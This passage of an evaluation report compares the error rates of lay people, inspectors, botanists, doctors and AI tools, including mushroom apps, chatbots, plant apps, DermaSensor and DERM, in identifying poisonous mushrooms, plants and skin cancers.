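The dangerous-miss rate is therefore 13.8 percent if "unknown" answers are counted and 28.6 percent if they are left out. The lower rate better reflects what people would eat, assuming that someone who answers "unknown" would leave the mushroom alone. The higher rate describes people who gave a definite answer. They also wrongly rejected about a quarter of the edible mushrooms they judged.

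Accuracy varied widely between species. Nearly nine in ten people knew that the fly agaric, the red mushroom with white spots, is not for eating, but only 32 percent gave the right answer for the death cap. Schanz and Remmele write in their discussion that two-thirds of participants judged the death cap edible, but according to their results, that figure includes people who answered "unknown." They make the same mistake with the bitter bolete, which they say 94 percent judged edible. If both statements were true, these two species alone would bring the average share of "edible" answers for all six species to at least 27 percent, about twice what they measured.

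Neither rate applies directly to foragers. More than half of the participants had never collected mushrooms, and those who had did better. The harmful group also included the bitter bolete, which tastes unpleasant but is far less dangerous than a death cap. Still, these rates are much closer to a lay baseline than the basket counts, because everyone took the same test and the correct answers were known in advance.

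### How often inspectors err

In 2022, the Swiss inspectors carried out 28,000 inspections, checking 40 tonnes of mushrooms and releasing 33 tonnes for eating. They removed a record 54 kilograms of deadly species, and Switzerland had no serious or fatal mushroom poisonings that year, according to Swissinfo (2023). Earlier years had up to five serious cases.

If 2 to 3 percent of the 28,000 harvests contained a lethal mushroom, as in the earlier season, inspectors handled roughly 560 to 840 lethal baskets. None led to a serious poisoning. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the share of lethal baskets that inspectors miss and that cause a serious poisoning is between 1 in 280 and 1 in 190. That is reassuring for a forager with a lethal basket, but it is still far higher than 1 in 10,000.

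It is also a limit on the number of poisonings, which may be lower than the number of misses. An inspector could overlook a deadly mushroom and the forager could still throw it away, eat too little to become seriously ill, or fall ill without anyone connecting the illness to the inspection. The count excludes milder poisonings, and the poison centre registered 25 percent more mushroom poisonings of all kinds in 2022 than in 2021.

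The absence of serious poisonings seems to cover the whole country, including people who never consulted an inspector. If so, the inspectors' work cannot fully explain it, and some of it was luck.

The poison centre's practice is better evidence of the inspectors' reliability. Tox Info Suisse tells people with symptoms that the key criterion for whether a death cap could be responsible is whether an official inspection body checked the mushrooms. Toxicologists who deal with these cases every autumn would presumably drop that criterion if inspected mushrooms regularly turned out to be death caps. But the practice could also hide inspectors' errors, because a doctor who hears that an inspector approved the meal may be slower to order a test for amatoxins.

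The inspectors' false-alarm rate is just as uncertain. They held back 7 of the 40 tonnes, or 17.5 percent, but that includes inedible and spoiled mushrooms as well as poisonous ones. No one can tell from these weights how much of the 7 tonnes people could safely have eaten.

Measuring misses directly would require checking the inspectors' decisions by another method. A laboratory could DNA-test a slice of every hundredth mushroom that inspectors release. Nearly all of these would be harmless, so it would be quicker for researchers to slip known deadly mushrooms into baskets and count how many the inspectors release. The researchers would have to collect every basket before anyone took it home.

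Chemists have tried something similar in Guizhou, the province where the family trusted an AI's "non-toxic" verdict. *Application of Graphitized Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes Combined with Orbitrap High-Resolution Mass Spectrometry* describes toxin tests on 45 samples from areas where mushroom poisoning is common. Samples that local staff had identified by eye as death caps did contain amatoxins. Samples that did not look like *Amanita* also contained them, with 114 milligrams per kilogram of alpha-amanitin, one of the main amatoxins. Samples that members of the public had taken for edible species contained small amounts of two other poisons. The project was a trial of the chemical method, so it cannot provide an error rate for the staff, but the same method could be used to check mushrooms that inspectors have cleared.

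### Mushroom apps

In *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, an early study from the Australian state of Victoria, Hodgson and colleagues (2023) tested apps on pictures of 78 specimens that people had sent to the state's poison centre and botanic gardens in 2020 and 2021. A mycologist confirmed the species, and three researchers tested each app independently.

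| App | All specimens named correctly | Poisonous specimens | Death caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

Picture Mushroom was the most accurate app overall, at 49 percent, but Mushroom Identificator recognised the most death caps. If these rankings are real, a buyer who chose by overall accuracy would have picked the wrong app for the deadliest species. They may not be, because the 95 percent interval for Picture Mushroom's overall accuracy ran from 0 to 100 percent.

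These figures measure whether the species was identified correctly, so not every error was dangerous. Hodgson and colleagues concluded that apps might one day help toxicologists and the public, but that nobody should use them alone to rule out a poisonous mushroom.

A newer study in *npj Science of Food* tested 12 tools on over 100 pictures of nearly 60 species. According to the Sentinel-Times, the best tool failed almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple.

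The difference between the best tool's accuracy of about 86 percent and the earlier 49 percent may not reflect progress, because the two studies used different apps and different pictures. Specimens that reach a poison centre may also be harder to identify than those in an ordinary test, since some arrive half-eaten or in pieces. The best tool made 14 errors in 100 photographs, so its long-run error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 22 percent. Its score was also probably helped by luck, since it was the highest of 12 tools.

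Even with one error in seven, a forager who asks about five different species would get at least one wrong name more than half the time, if the errors are independent. The overall failure rate does not show how many of those wrong names would lead someone to eat a poisonous mushroom.

As of 2026, medical reviewers Dimitrova and colleagues still consider mushroom apps too inaccurate to use safely, and would accept them only as auxiliary or educational tools.

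### General-purpose AI models

Many foragers now send their photographs to a general chatbot instead of a mushroom app. The software company Quesma tested recent models of this kind on 1,040 photographs from FungiTastic, usually 20 of each species. The species included mushrooms that can legally be sold in Poland, mushrooms from a list of deadly species, and a few other poisonous ones. The models saw one photograph at a time and had to give the Latin names of the five most likely species.

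Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash got 64 percent of the species right with its first guess, and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 61 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 53 percent and DeepSeek's V4 Flash Vision 30 percent. Quesma then counted how often each model gave a poisonous mushroom the name of an edible species. Both Gemini models made this error about 12 percent of the time, and Qwen3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, made it more than a third of the time. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 made few such errors, but only because it often gave no guess.

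The danger varied widely between species. The table gives results for the models as a group, so the best models did better than these figures.

| Deadly species | Named correctly | Given an edible species' name | Typical edible name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | 46% | 17% | Grisette |
| Funeral bell (the deadly galerina) | 39% | 23% | Sheathed woodtuft |
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% | The miller |
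| Splendid webcap | 16% | 27% | Chanterelle |
| Fatal dapperling | 5% | 32% | White dapperling |

The models identified the fool's funnel correctly six times as often as the fatal dapperling, but they were also more likely to mistake the fool's funnel for an edible species. When they misidentified the dapperling, they often chose another poisonous species, which would still have kept the forager from eating it. Ranking the risks of these two mushrooms by species accuracy would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

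The best models can name far more mushrooms than ordinary people can, but their rate of dangerous errors was close to that in the German survey. The models gave about 12 percent of poisonous mushrooms an edible name, while the survey participants called 13.8 percent of harmful ones edible. The participants' rate was this low because they answered "unknown" half the time. Among those who gave a definite answer, it was 28.6 percent, more than twice that of the Gemini models. A good model may well be safer than a lay user who guesses, but not much safer than one who admits ignorance. However, the two tests used different species and photographs, and only an experiment with the same pictures could settle the comparison.

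Specialised training seems to help. The model that won FungiCLEF in 2023 classified 5.31 percent of poisonous finds as edible, less than half Gemini's rate, although it could use all the photographs of a find and was tested on a different mix of species.

The Quesma test is a poor imitation of a real conversation. The models could answer only with Latin names, so they couldn't warn the user, ask for a picture of the stem base or say that nobody should eat a mushroom based on a photograph. On the other hand, the pictures come from a public collection, and some models may have been trained on them, which could have raised their scores. The list of deadly species includes ergot, a fungus that grows on grain and that no forager would eat. It also includes the yellow knight, which some countries treat as edible and others as deadly.

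Telling the models that the photographs came from Denmark did not improve their answers. The specialised Danish model described earlier did benefit from details such as habitat and month, so general models may not yet use such details well, or the country alone may be too little information to help. Google and Anthropic have released newer models since Quesma's test, and the 12 percent may not hold for them.

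### General models and specialist models

Two other tests from 2026 suggest where general models go wrong. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on photographs of organisms. The models were asked about each level of classification, from the broadest group down to the species. On average, they got the phylum right 72 percent of the time and the full scientific name 12 percent of the time.

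BioCLIP-2, a model trained on pictures of living things, outscored the best general model by a wider margin as the questions became finer. At the level of class, which separates mammals from birds, it scored 87.4 percent and the best general model 73.1 percent. For the scientific name, the scores were 54.4 and 26.9 percent. The finest level matters most to foragers, since the genus *Amanita* contains both good edible mushrooms and the death cap. Larger models improved mainly on the broad groups, which models already identified fairly well. But none of the 18 models had more than 38.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

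Even smaller models could be useful in a wood without a phone signal, where an app has to run on the phone itself. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could pick the right animal from a list of 96 species. It compared four general models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with the original BioCLIP, which has only 0.3 billion. On clear photographs, BioCLIP scored 89.7 percent and the best general model scored 56.5 percent. Since BioCLIP is much smaller, its lead probably comes from its training pictures.

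Every model did worse on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, which are often blurred, dark or badly framed. BioCLIP fell to 71 percent and the best general model to 32 percent on closely cropped images. Animals differ from mushrooms in many ways, but bad photographs probably make mushrooms harder to identify too, because BioCLIP did worse on them despite its specialist training. When the general models had to name a species without a list to choose from, 5.9 to 9.6 percent of their answers were plausible Latin names for species that do not exist.

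### Botanists and AI on the same photographs

A 2014 experiment, *Man vs. Machine*, compared experts and AI more directly. Volunteers ranging from leading botanists to complete beginners tried to identify some of the pictures from that year's LifeCLEF plant contest. *Plant identification* compares their 16 sets of answers with 27 from computer systems. The best systems clearly outperformed beginners and competed with experienced botanists, but were far behind the best experts.

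By 2018 the gap had narrowed. *Overview of ExpertLifeCLEF 2018* (Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, 2025) describes a contest between nine experts on French flora and 19 AI systems from four research teams. A botanist and a supervised amateur used two smartphones to photograph plants in a Paris botanical garden and in the countryside near Montpellier. They deliberately included plants from groups that people often confuse. They took about fifteen pictures of each plant, and the organisers kept one to five at random, so flowers or other useful parts were sometimes missing. The final test had 216 pictures of 75 plants.

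Experts had identified the plants in the field, where they could examine the whole plant, so the reference standard did not depend on the photographs. The nine botanists could use any books they liked.

| Contestant | Correct first answers | Plants out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Best botanist | 96% | 72 |
| Best AI system | 84% | 63 |
| Middle-ranking botanist | 80% | 60 |
| Middle-ranking AI system | 64% | 48 |
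| Lowest-scoring botanist | 61.3% | 46 |
| Lowest-scoring AI system | 32% | 24 |

Four botanists scored above 80 percent, and the best AI outscored the other five. It beat the group's median botanist by only three plants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also between the best of 19 AI attempts and a typical botanist. A typical AI system would have scored lower than nearly all the botanists.

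The best botanist and the best AI rarely misidentified the same plant. Of the 75 plants, the botanist missed three, and the AI's first answer was wrong for twelve. Both missed the same two, which were cultivated plants outside the botanist's main field, and the AI ranked the right species third for each. For seven of the ten plants that only the AI missed, the right species was its second or third answer. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have identified 73 of the 75.

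Goëau and colleagues traced one of the AI's worst errors to its training pictures, which mostly showed the plant with open yellow flowers, while the test picture showed only beige buds. A person can look up how the buds differ in a good plant identification guide, but a system trained only on pictures needs pictures of the buds in its training data. Two other failures involved *Lathyrus* and *Galium*, genera with many similar species. The best AI score on this test set was 73.3 percent in the previous experiment, so AI was already improving quickly.

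The next contest used tropical plants, and people and AI both did much worse. *Overview of LifeCLEF Plant Identification task 2019* (2025) reports that the five experts scored 67.5, 59.8, 37.6, 32.5 and 15.4 percent. The best AI scored about 31 percent, beating only the lowest-scoring expert. The organisers say the task was hard partly because photographs leave out clues such as smell, leaf texture, root shape and habitat. The AI systems also had few good pictures of these species to learn from.

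An evaluator who called AI "as good as a botanist" based on the 2018 result would therefore have been wrong about tropical plants a year later. The experts also scored much lower on tropical plants, where all but the best did worse than the lowest-scoring botanist on the French plants. These AI systems are now seven or eight years old, so their scores are out of date, but an expert baseline still has to specify which plants the experts know.

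### Plant apps in the field

Contest organisers choose their plants, whereas a surveyor has to identify whatever grows in the plot, including seedlings and half-eaten leaves. In *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, Wanigasinghe, Haughland and colleagues (2026) tested two free apps on plants from survey plots in Alberta, Canada. Two botanists surveyed 54 plots, each smaller than one square metre, and marked individual plants, which another team photographed. The test used 5,291 pictures of 119 species.

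Flora Incognita's first suggestion was right for 79.2 percent of pictures and iNaturalist's for 66.5 percent. Flora Incognita's figure excludes 209 pictures for which its confidence was so low that it would not have made a suggestion. Counting those as failures would lower its score to about 76 percent. Combining several pictures of the same plant raised accuracy by 6 percentage points for iNaturalist and 1.7 for Flora Incognita. Grasses and similar plants were much easier to identify from pictures of their flowers or seed heads.

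Neither app reached the expert benchmark of 90 to 95 percent accuracy. That benchmark comes from a review of 59 earlier studies, in which surveyors misidentified 5 to 10 percent of plants, and does not measure the accuracy of the two botanists in Alberta. After examining specimens in the laboratory, the team refined about 11 percent of the botanists' field identifications, though some of these changes may have made a name more precise rather than corrected an error.

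Wanigasinghe and colleagues found 14 earlier app studies from 2019 to 2025, with accuracy ranging from 44 to 98.8 percent and averaging 73.5 percent. Accuracy varied partly because some researchers tested flowering plants in good condition, while others used whatever plants they found.

In a study of six apps and 38 plant species, PlantNet and LeafSnap identified flowers more accurately than leaves. PlantNet scored highest, with 88.2 percent for flowers and 80.4 percent for leaves, according to Inverse. LeafSnap scored 83.5 and 77.1 percent. Google Lens identified 67.8 percent of the flowers correctly. iNaturalist scored only 3.5 percent, mainly because it tends to name only the genus. Strict scoring counts that as a failure, but it is a cautious answer when the photograph does not show enough to distinguish the species. Scimex's *Using plant ID apps to forage could land you a deadly dinner*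 warned foragers that even the best apps in the study were wrong about one time in eight.

Toxic plants have received much less testing. The 38 species included two of these, foxglove and enchanter's nightshade, and *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications* reports that no app identified either consistently. It also cites an earlier test of 17 toxic plants, in which PlantNet recognised eight and PlantSnap recognised one. With so few plants tested, PlantNet's long-run recognition rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 69 percent.

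These scores also count only correct names. To count dangerous misses, testers would have to record each wrong name and check whether it refers to a plant people eat, as Quesma did for mushrooms. Leaves deserve particular attention because foragers often gather them before the plant flowers, and the apps were worse at identifying plants from their leaves.

### The results side by side

The last column gives the dangerous-miss rate where it is known. The rows come from different tests, so only rows that use the same test material allow a direct comparison between people and AI.

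| Who or what | Material | Correct species names | Harmful items called edible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 747 lay adults in Germany | Photographs of 12 mushrooms | 16.7% | 13.8% of all answers; 28.6% without "unknown" (includes inedible species) |
| Swiss inspectors, 2022 | Whole harvests, 28,000 inspections | – | – |
| Three mushroom apps, 2023 study | Photographs of 78 specimens | 35–49% | – |
| Twelve mushroom tools, *npj Science of Food* | More than 100 photographs | Under 10% to about 86% | – |
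| Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 Flash | 1,040 mushroom photographs | 61–64% | About 12% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Same 1,040 photographs | – | Over a third |
| FungiCLEF 2023 winner | Contest finds, often with several photographs | – | 5.31% |
| Nine botanists, 2018 | 216 photographs of 75 French plants | 61.3–96% | – |
| Best AI system, 2018 | Same 216 photographs | 84% | – |
| Five botanists, 2019 | Photographs of tropical plants | 15.4–67.5% | – |
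| Best AI system, 2019 | Same tropical plants | About 31% | – |
| Flora Incognita and iNaturalist | 5,291 photographs from plots in Alberta | 79.2% and 66.5% | – |
| PlantNet and PlantSnap | 17 toxic plants | 47% and 5.9% | – |

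## How often doctors and AI misjudge skin lesions

Researchers know far more about doctors' errors on moles than about inspectors' errors on mushrooms, because a doctor can remove a suspicious mole and have a pathologist examine it under a microscope. Lay people's errors on moles are much less well understood, because tests with photographs don't measure whether people would notice a melanoma on their own backs.

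Phone apps have not been reliable enough to replace a lay user's own judgement. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* lists two reviews of apps that people use to check their own skin. Sensitivity for melanoma ranged from 7 to 73 percent in the 2018 review, and sensitivity for any skin cancer ranged from 0 to 97 percent in the 2020 review. These apps are old, but someone who trusted the worst of them would have been better off using no app.

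### Doctors with and without a dermatoscope

More than 84 percent of melanomas in English records first came to a doctor's attention in primary care, according to *Dermoscopy use in UK primary care*. General practitioners mostly examine skin with the naked eye, while many dermatologists use a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that shows structures the eye cannot see.

*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports these melanoma results from a 2025 meta-analysis of 100 studies, for doctors who used a dermatoscope or its pictures.

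| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced dermatologists | 85.7% | 81.3% |
| Inexperienced dermatologists | 78.0% | 69.5% |
| Primary care doctors | 49.5% | 91.3% |

Even experienced dermatologists missed about one melanoma in seven. Primary care doctors missed half but raised the fewest false alarms, so they missed melanomas partly because they flagged too few lesions.

Higher sensitivity can reflect more caution rather than more skill. In a test by Ferris and colleagues, which *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* summarises, board-certified dermatologists had a sensitivity of 64.7 percent and a specificity of 65.4 percent, while physician assistants in dermatology had 80.5 and 48.1 percent. The physician assistants caught more of the harmful lesions but also flagged more of the harmless ones, and sensitivity and specificity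 add up to about 130 for both groups. An evaluator who looked only at misses would have ranked the physician assistants first. A 2025 reader study, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, grouped its 41 readers by their scores in practice rounds rather than by job title.

Experienced dermatologists in the 2025 meta-analysis had 5.7 times higher odds of diagnosing melanoma accurately with a dermatoscope than by clinical examination alone. If their specificity stayed at 81.3 percent, their sensitivity by eye would be very roughly 50 percent. The gap looks smaller for basal cell carcinoma, a common and much less deadly skin cancer. *From the Cochrane Library* summarises a 2018 Cochrane review of doctors who examined patients in person. At a fixed specificity of 80 percent, the doctors caught an estimated 79 percent of these cancers by eye and 93 percent when they also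 used a dermatoscope.

Jones, Jurascheck and colleagues (2019), in *Dermoscopy for melanoma detection and triage in primary care*, warn that untrained clinicians may do no better with a dermatoscope than by eye. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* makes the same point about novices. Dermatology Times (2025) puts primary care doctors' sensitivity by eye at around 40 percent.

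### When pathologists disagree about the slide

All these figures use the pathologist's diagnosis as the correct answer. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, tested how reliable that diagnosis is. Elmore had a personal reason to study this, because three pathologists had read her own skin biopsy and their diagnoses ranged from benign to invasive melanoma.

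The team recruited 187 pathologists in ten US states and divided 240 biopsies into five sets of 48. Each pathologist read one set, so 36 to 39 pathologists examined the same glass slide of each lesion. At least eight months later, 118 of them read the same slides again without knowing it. Three experienced specialists had agreed on a reference diagnosis for every case. Because pathologists use dozens of terms for these lesions, the team sorted the answers into five classes by how much treatment each diagnosis would call for.

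| Class | Examples | Same pathologist agreed on second reading | Two pathologists agreed | Agreed with the expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 77% | 71% | 92% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| III | Severely abnormal mole, melanoma confined to the top layer of skin | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% | 43% |
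| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 83% | 77% | 72% |

Pathologists mostly agreed on harmless moles and advanced melanomas but disagreed about the lesions in between. For one slide, 36 pathologists used 18 diagnostic terms. The pathologists placed about 11 percent of the panel's invasive melanomas (classes IV and V) in the two lowest classes, yet 86 percent of them had described themselves as at least moderately confident in judging such lesions.

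Misdiagnosis is less common in ordinary practice, because most biopsies are of harmless moles. Elmore and colleagues estimated that an expert panel would confirm 83 percent of diagnoses in the general population, and would consider 8 percent too severe and 9 percent too mild. The study's participants also worked from a single slide, without the second opinions and extra laboratory tests they could request at work.

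Errors in the reference standard can still make a good tool look bad. According to the same estimates, the panel would downgrade 16 percent of patients diagnosed with invasive melanoma to the two lowest classes. An AI that agreed with the panel about every lesion would therefore appear to miss 16 of every 100 invasive melanomas if testers scored it against individual pathologists' diagnoses. An AI that repeated the pathologists' mistakes would score higher.

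A panel reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions*, 16 recognised experts classified 48 lesions. Their agreement was about 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Second opinions can also change a patient's treatment. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* reports that two specialists at a melanoma unit reviewed 121 lesions and changed five diagnoses from benign mole to melanoma. Those lesions were probably harder than average to diagnose. Microscopy seems to be a good but imperfect standard, and *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* calls it the "14-Karat Gold Standard".

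### AI against dermatologists, from photographs to clinics

Early comparisons between AI and dermatologists used sets of dermatoscope pictures, and AI usually did better. Haenssle and colleagues gave 100 pictures to 58 dermatologists, who had a sensitivity of 86.6 percent and a specificity of 71.3 percent. When the dermatologists also had clinical information and ordinary photographs, these figures rose to 88.9 and 75.7 percent, according to *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer*. The AI's specificity was significantly higher in both comparisons, even though it was given only the dermatoscope pictures. *Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Based Approaches Applied to Non-Invasive Imaging* reports that, in a later test, Brinker and colleagues' AI outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists. At the dermatologists' average sensitivity of 74.1 percent, the AI's specificity was 86.5 percent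 and theirs was 60 percent.

In 2019, Tschandl and colleagues published the largest of these tests, which grew out of an international contest for algorithms. According to *What is AI?*, they recruited 511 readers from the World Dermoscopy Congress, including dermatologists, trainees and general practitioners, and gave them images in batches of 30. The best algorithms correctly identified more lesions than the human experts did.

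*Assessment of deep neural networks* found that an algorithm roughly matched doctors on photographs but was less accurate than they were in the clinic. When 44 dermatologists judged photographs of 30 cases each, the algorithm was about as good as they were at telling malignant lesions from benign ones. The researchers also compared it with the diagnoses that attending physicians had made in 10,315 real cases. Averaged across diseases, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 65.4 percent of the time and the algorithm's 42.6 percent. Part of that gap may come from the task, since naming the exact disease is harder than deciding whether a lesion is malignant. The physicians could also examine and question their patients.

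Prospective studies, which enrol patients before anyone knows the diagnosis, are a better test. When the meta-analysis described earlier pooled such studies, it found that AI and dermatologists had nearly equal sensitivity and specificity. Its three comparisons within the same clinic are more informative, and two of them report more than one AI result.

| Sensitivity: AI | Sensitivity: dermatologists | Specificity: AI | Specificity: dermatologists |
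|---|---|---|---|
| 50.9% | 61.8% | 94.0% and 98.3% | 85.5% |
| 88.1% and 83.1% | 96.6% | 78.8% and 75.3% | 29.3% |
| 81.6% | 84.2% | 88.9% | 72.1% |

*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* describes the AI's sensitivity as comparable to dermatologists' and emphasises its higher specificity, which could spare patients unnecessary biopsies. But the AI missed a larger share of melanomas than dermatologists did in all three clinics. Where dermatologists caught 96.6 percent of melanomas, missing about 3 in 100, the AI missed 12 in 100 in the better of its two results.

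Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm ratio, which is how many times worse a missed melanoma is than a false alarm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lesions in that clinic were melanomas. The AI would raise about 445 fewer false alarms than the dermatologists and miss 8 or 9 more melanomas, so it does less harm only if the ratio is below about 52. Most patients would probably set it higher.

There is less evidence for general chatbots than for specialised systems. Four chatbots scored poorly on nail disease, as described earlier, but those scores cannot be used to estimate an error rate for melanoma.

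### DermaSensor and the primary care doctor

DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines white light on a lesion and uses AI to classify the light that scatters back. It displays either "Investigate Further" or "Monitor". In January 2024 the FDA authorised it for doctors who are not dermatologists, to help them decide whether to refer patients aged 40 or over. The doctor must already find the lesion suspicious and may not rely on the device alone.

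The agency's decision summary, in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc* (2024), describes the main study, in which 30 primary care doctors in the United States and Australia enrolled 1,005 patients with 1,579 suspicious lesions. Every lesion was biopsied, and two to five specialist pathologists checked each result. They found 224 high-risk lesions, meaning melanomas, severely abnormal moles, and basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas. The table adds a simple alternative, referring everyone.

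| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | High-risk lesions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors | 83.0% | 54.2% | 38 | 621 |
| DermaSensor | 95.5% | 20.7% | 10 | 1,074 |
| Nobody: refer every lesion | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1,355 |

The FDA accepted two main criteria. DermaSensor's sensitivity had to be higher than the doctors', and its sensitivity and specificity had to add up to more than 100 percent. The second criterion is very weak, because any device that does better than chance meets it. A device that flagged 95 percent of lesions at random would have a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 5 percent, which add up to 100. DermaSensor's figures add up to 116 percent and the doctors' to 137.

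The FDA summary estimates that if the doctors had been cautious enough to match the device's sensitivity, their specificity would have fallen to 9.0 percent, less than half the device's 20.7 percent. Their higher total therefore does not prove that they were better judges.

On its own, DermaSensor is the best of the three options only in a narrow range, when a miss is about 16 to 28 times as bad as a false alarm. It catches 28 more high-risk lesions than the doctors but raises 453 more false alarms, so below that range the doctors do less harm. Above it, referring every lesion does less harm. Doctors who use the device as intended also apply their own judgment, so these limits describe the device and not the care that patients receive.

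The study also had a secondary goal based on dermatologists' sensitivity, which a literature review had put at about 90 percent. DermaSensor exceeded that figure for the three cancers together, but it caught only 24 of 29 melanomas, the most dangerous of the three. That is 82.8 percent, although with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 64 to 94 percent. The high overall score came mostly from the other two cancers, of which it caught nearly 98 percent.

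Negative results were also hard to reproduce. In a separate study of 64 lesions, agreement between repeated scans was 94.8 percent for positive results but only 46.0 percent for negative ones. A patient given the negative result, "Monitor", might well have received the opposite answer on a second scan. In the main study, a lesion rated "Monitor" still had a 3.4 percent chance of being malignant, according to DermaSensor, which makes the device.

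A different cut-off could make the device raise far fewer false alarms. Dermatology Times reports a sensitivity of 86.4 percent and a specificity of 67.2 percent at an "optimized" threshold. Both figures are higher than those of the doctors in the main study, so that comparison doesn't require a harm ratio. But a cut-off that researchers choose after seeing the results tends to look better than it will on new patients, and this one's sensitivity would fall short of the 90 percent goal.

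DermaSensor (2026) announced in June that it had received the CE mark, which allows it to sell the device in Europe, and had begun collaborating with Britain's National Health Service (NHS). In September, it announced a launch in Germany.

### DERM and the specialist

DERM, from the London company Skin Analytics, is used later, after a GP has urgently referred a patient for suspected skin cancer. Staff photograph the lesion with a dermatoscope attached to a phone. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the service can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the lesion. Otherwise, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely.

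NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, therefore compared DERM with specialists. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) considers both dermatologists who judge pictures remotely and those who see the patient. The figures cover all the skin cancers that DERM looks for.

| Study | Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
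|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005 | DERM | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| DERM-005 | Remote dermatologists | 97.0% | 71.9% |
| DERM-003 | DERM | 96.0% | 45.0% |
| DERM-003 | Dermatologists face to face | 93.8% | 77.4% |

DERM had about the same specificity as remote dermatologists but raised more than twice as many false alarms as dermatologists who saw the patient in person. NICE's committee concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than either group, because the margins of uncertainty overlapped. This does not show that they are equally sensitive. In DERM-005, DERM missed 6 percent of cancers and the remote dermatologists missed 3 percent, but DERM's true miss rate could be as high as 15 percent. Neither study formally tested for equivalence.

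DERM-003 had a weaker reference standard than the DermaSensor study. A single dermatologist's diagnosis counted as the truth for lesions that nobody biopsied, which worried the committee. If that dermatologist and DERM both missed a cancer, the study would have recorded DERM's answer as correct.

At two NHS hospital trusts, dermatologists acting as second readers overturned 40 to 50 percent of the cases that the AI tool DERM had marked as suitable for discharge. One analysis estimated that a second reader could raise sensitivity from 95 to about 98 percent. That would prevent about 3 in 5 misses, but the overturned discharges would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

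NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the NHS used DERM. The final guidance, published in May 2025, allows the NHS to use it for three years while the company collects evidence. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends that new sites consider starting with a second reader and let DERM work alone once they are confident in how they use it.

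In March 2026 NICE also stopped treating the comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of remote dermatologists as "essential" evidence. *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* now lists it as evidence that only supports a decision. NICE now rates the existing evidence on that comparison as good but indirect. The committee could therefore approve DERM permanently without direct evidence on whether it misses more cancers than the specialists it replaces.

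The NHS is expanding its use of DERM. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that DERM was already running in 25 trusts when the South East region began introducing it in all 18 of its own. Skin Analytics expects the region to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals early, although it also gives a figure of 40 percent.

Skin Analytics reports from its monitoring data that DERM has a sensitivity of about 98 percent and is right 99.5 percent of the time when it rules out skin cancer. The second figure is high partly because most referred patients have no cancer. The company has assessed more than 250,000 patients and found more than 25,000 cancers, or about one in ten, so a tool that discharged people at random would be right about 90 percent of the time. If those 25,000 cancers were 98 percent of the total, DERM missed about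 500, though a second reader may have caught some of them.

Stanciuc also cites a 2024 white paper by the consultancy Edge Health, in which dermatologists who saw patients face to face were right 98.9 percent of the time when they ruled out melanoma. DERM was right 99.8 percent of the time among patients with a similar rate of melanoma. The dermatologists therefore missed 11 melanomas per 1,000 patients they cleared, and DERM missed 2. But a dermatologist or AI that clears only the most obviously harmless moles will do well on this measure, so the number of patients each cleared also matters.

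### Darker skin

Neither product has much evidence on darker skin. The DermaSensor study included only 12 melanomas or severely abnormal moles in people with the three darkest of six standard skin types. The device caught 10 and the primary care doctors caught 8. The difference is only two lesions, although the FDA interprets it in its summary as suggesting a margin of safety. The device's true sensitivity in this group could be from about 52 to 98 percent, and the doctors' from about 35 to 90 percent. According to the label, doctors should therefore base referrals of pigmented lesions in these patients mainly on their own clinical concern.

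People with black skin made up 0 percent of participants in one DERM study and 1 percent in the other. Skin Analytics' more recent data showed no missed cancers in people with the two darkest skin types. But Black and Asian patients account for fewer than 1 in 200 British skin cancer diagnoses, according to NICE, so the data may include very few cancers. If it included ten and DERM caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent. NICE requires a health professional to review every lesion on black or brown skin, and lists accuracy in this group as an essential gap in the evidence.

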